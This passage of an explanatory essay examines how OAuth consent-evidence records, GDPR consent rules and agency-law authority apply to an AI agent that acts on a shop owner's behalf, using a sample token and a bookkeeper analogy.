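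Liu and colleagues put a similar record in the agent's token. A companion Internet-Draft, `draft-liu-oauth-authorization-evidence`, defines the entry, and the draft's name marks it as an individual proposal. For the shop it could look like this, without its audit fields:

```json
{
  "type": "authorization_evidence",
  "evidence": {
    "id": "consent-5520",
    "user_confirmation": {
      "displayed_content": "Post corrections under $500. Pauses during audits.",
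      "user_action": "confirmed_via_button_click",
      "timestamp": 1791795540
    },
    "as_signature": "signature-of-the-authorization-server"
  }
}
```

The owner clicked at 08:59, a minute before the server issued her token. The token keeps a trace of the screen and also refers to the policy, so an auditor can compare the two and notice that the pause during audits promised on the screen is missing from the policy. This is an improvement on an ordinary token, which keeps no trace of the screen. The sample token also has a `semantic_expansion_level` field, apparently to record how far the software went beyond the user's own words.

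The hash of the approved permissions in McGuinness's Mission draft can't show what the approval page displayed, so he leaves that to a companion document on consent evidence. A record of the page, tied to the hash, would provide that evidence.

Such a record can prove that the server attested to a certain text, that somebody in the owner's logged-in session pressed a button, and that nobody has altered the entry since. It can't prove that the owner read or understood the text, or that it was what she wanted. The record also stores the text without its layout, so it doesn't show whether the second sentence was in small grey type or behind a link marked "more".

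The signature comes from the authorization server, so if the user is in dispute with the company that runs it, a dishonest company could have signed text it never showed her. Sending her a copy immediately, as consent receipts do, makes this harder because she can object while she still remembers the page.

A fuller record could include her original instruction, how long the page was open, and how many requests she had already answered that day. Two seconds on a page with six terms would be good evidence that she hadn't read them. But companies have little reason to collect evidence against themselves, and some owners would dislike the monitoring. Her original instruction is probably the most useful addition, as it was with the unsuitable printer, because only it shows what she asked for before any software rephrased it.

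### When the law holds her to the credential

Article 4 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, defines consent as a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of a person's wishes. Under Article 7, an organisation that relies on consent to use someone's personal data must be able to show that the person consented, and must make withdrawing consent as easy as giving it. These tests would apply if the agent's company relied on the owner's consent to read her private messages. Her consent wouldn't cover her customers' details, because she can't consent on their behalf.

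A token alone would be poor evidence of valid consent because it doesn't show what the person learned about who would read their messages and why. A record of the consent screen helps, but even a signature may not be enough. In a 2020 case about Orange Romania, the EU's Court of Justice held that a signed contract didn't demonstrate valid consent if the company had ticked the consent box itself before the customer signed. A default setting that the person never changed would face a similar objection. Consent could also be challenged if the person gave permission with one click but has to find three separate pages to withdraw it.

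Agency law protects other people as well as the principal. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* distinguishes two kinds of authority, and both differ from GDPR consent in whose understanding counts.

| Legal test | Whose understanding counts | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Consent under the GDPR | The person whose data it is | What she knew and chose |
| Actual authority | The agent | What the agent reasonably believes the principal wants, given what the principal has conveyed to it |
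| Apparent authority | The third party who deals with the agent | What the third party reasonably believes, if that belief traces back to something the principal did |

Suppose the owner had a human bookkeeper and told him not to issue credits during an audit. He issues one for $480 anyway, and the customer, who doesn't know about the instruction, places a new order because of the credit. The bookkeeper had no actual authority to issue it. But if the owner had introduced him to customers as the person who handles their accounts, he probably had apparent authority, and the credit would bind the owner. She could still claim her loss from the bookkeeper.

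An AI agent complicates this because the *Restatement* doesn't treat a computer program as an agent in its own right. US statutes on electronic contracts allow software to form a contract if its actions are legally attributable to a person, so a court could reach a similar result by treating the AI agent as its owner's tool. Courts haven't settled how these rules apply to agents that choose their own actions.

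A credential could then bind her to more than she meant. She told the agent to stop during audits, but when she pressed Allow, the service received a token for posting corrections that didn't include this condition. If a customer or supplier reasonably relied on the agent's apparent authority, her private instruction might not help her. A vague permission can support their claim that the agent had authority, even though the same vagueness weakens her consent under data-protection law.

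Withdrawing consent raises the same problem. Under the *Restatement*, apparent authority can continue after actual authority ends, until the third party can no longer reasonably rely on it. If a service still accepts the agent's token eight minutes after the user revoked it, the company running the service might argue that it couldn't have known. That argument would be weak if the company also runs the authorization server that received the revocation.

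The owner has a practical reason to put her limits in the token, where other parties can read them. If the token contains the words "Pauses during audits", a service that checked it can hardly claim that it reasonably believed the agent could post during an audit.
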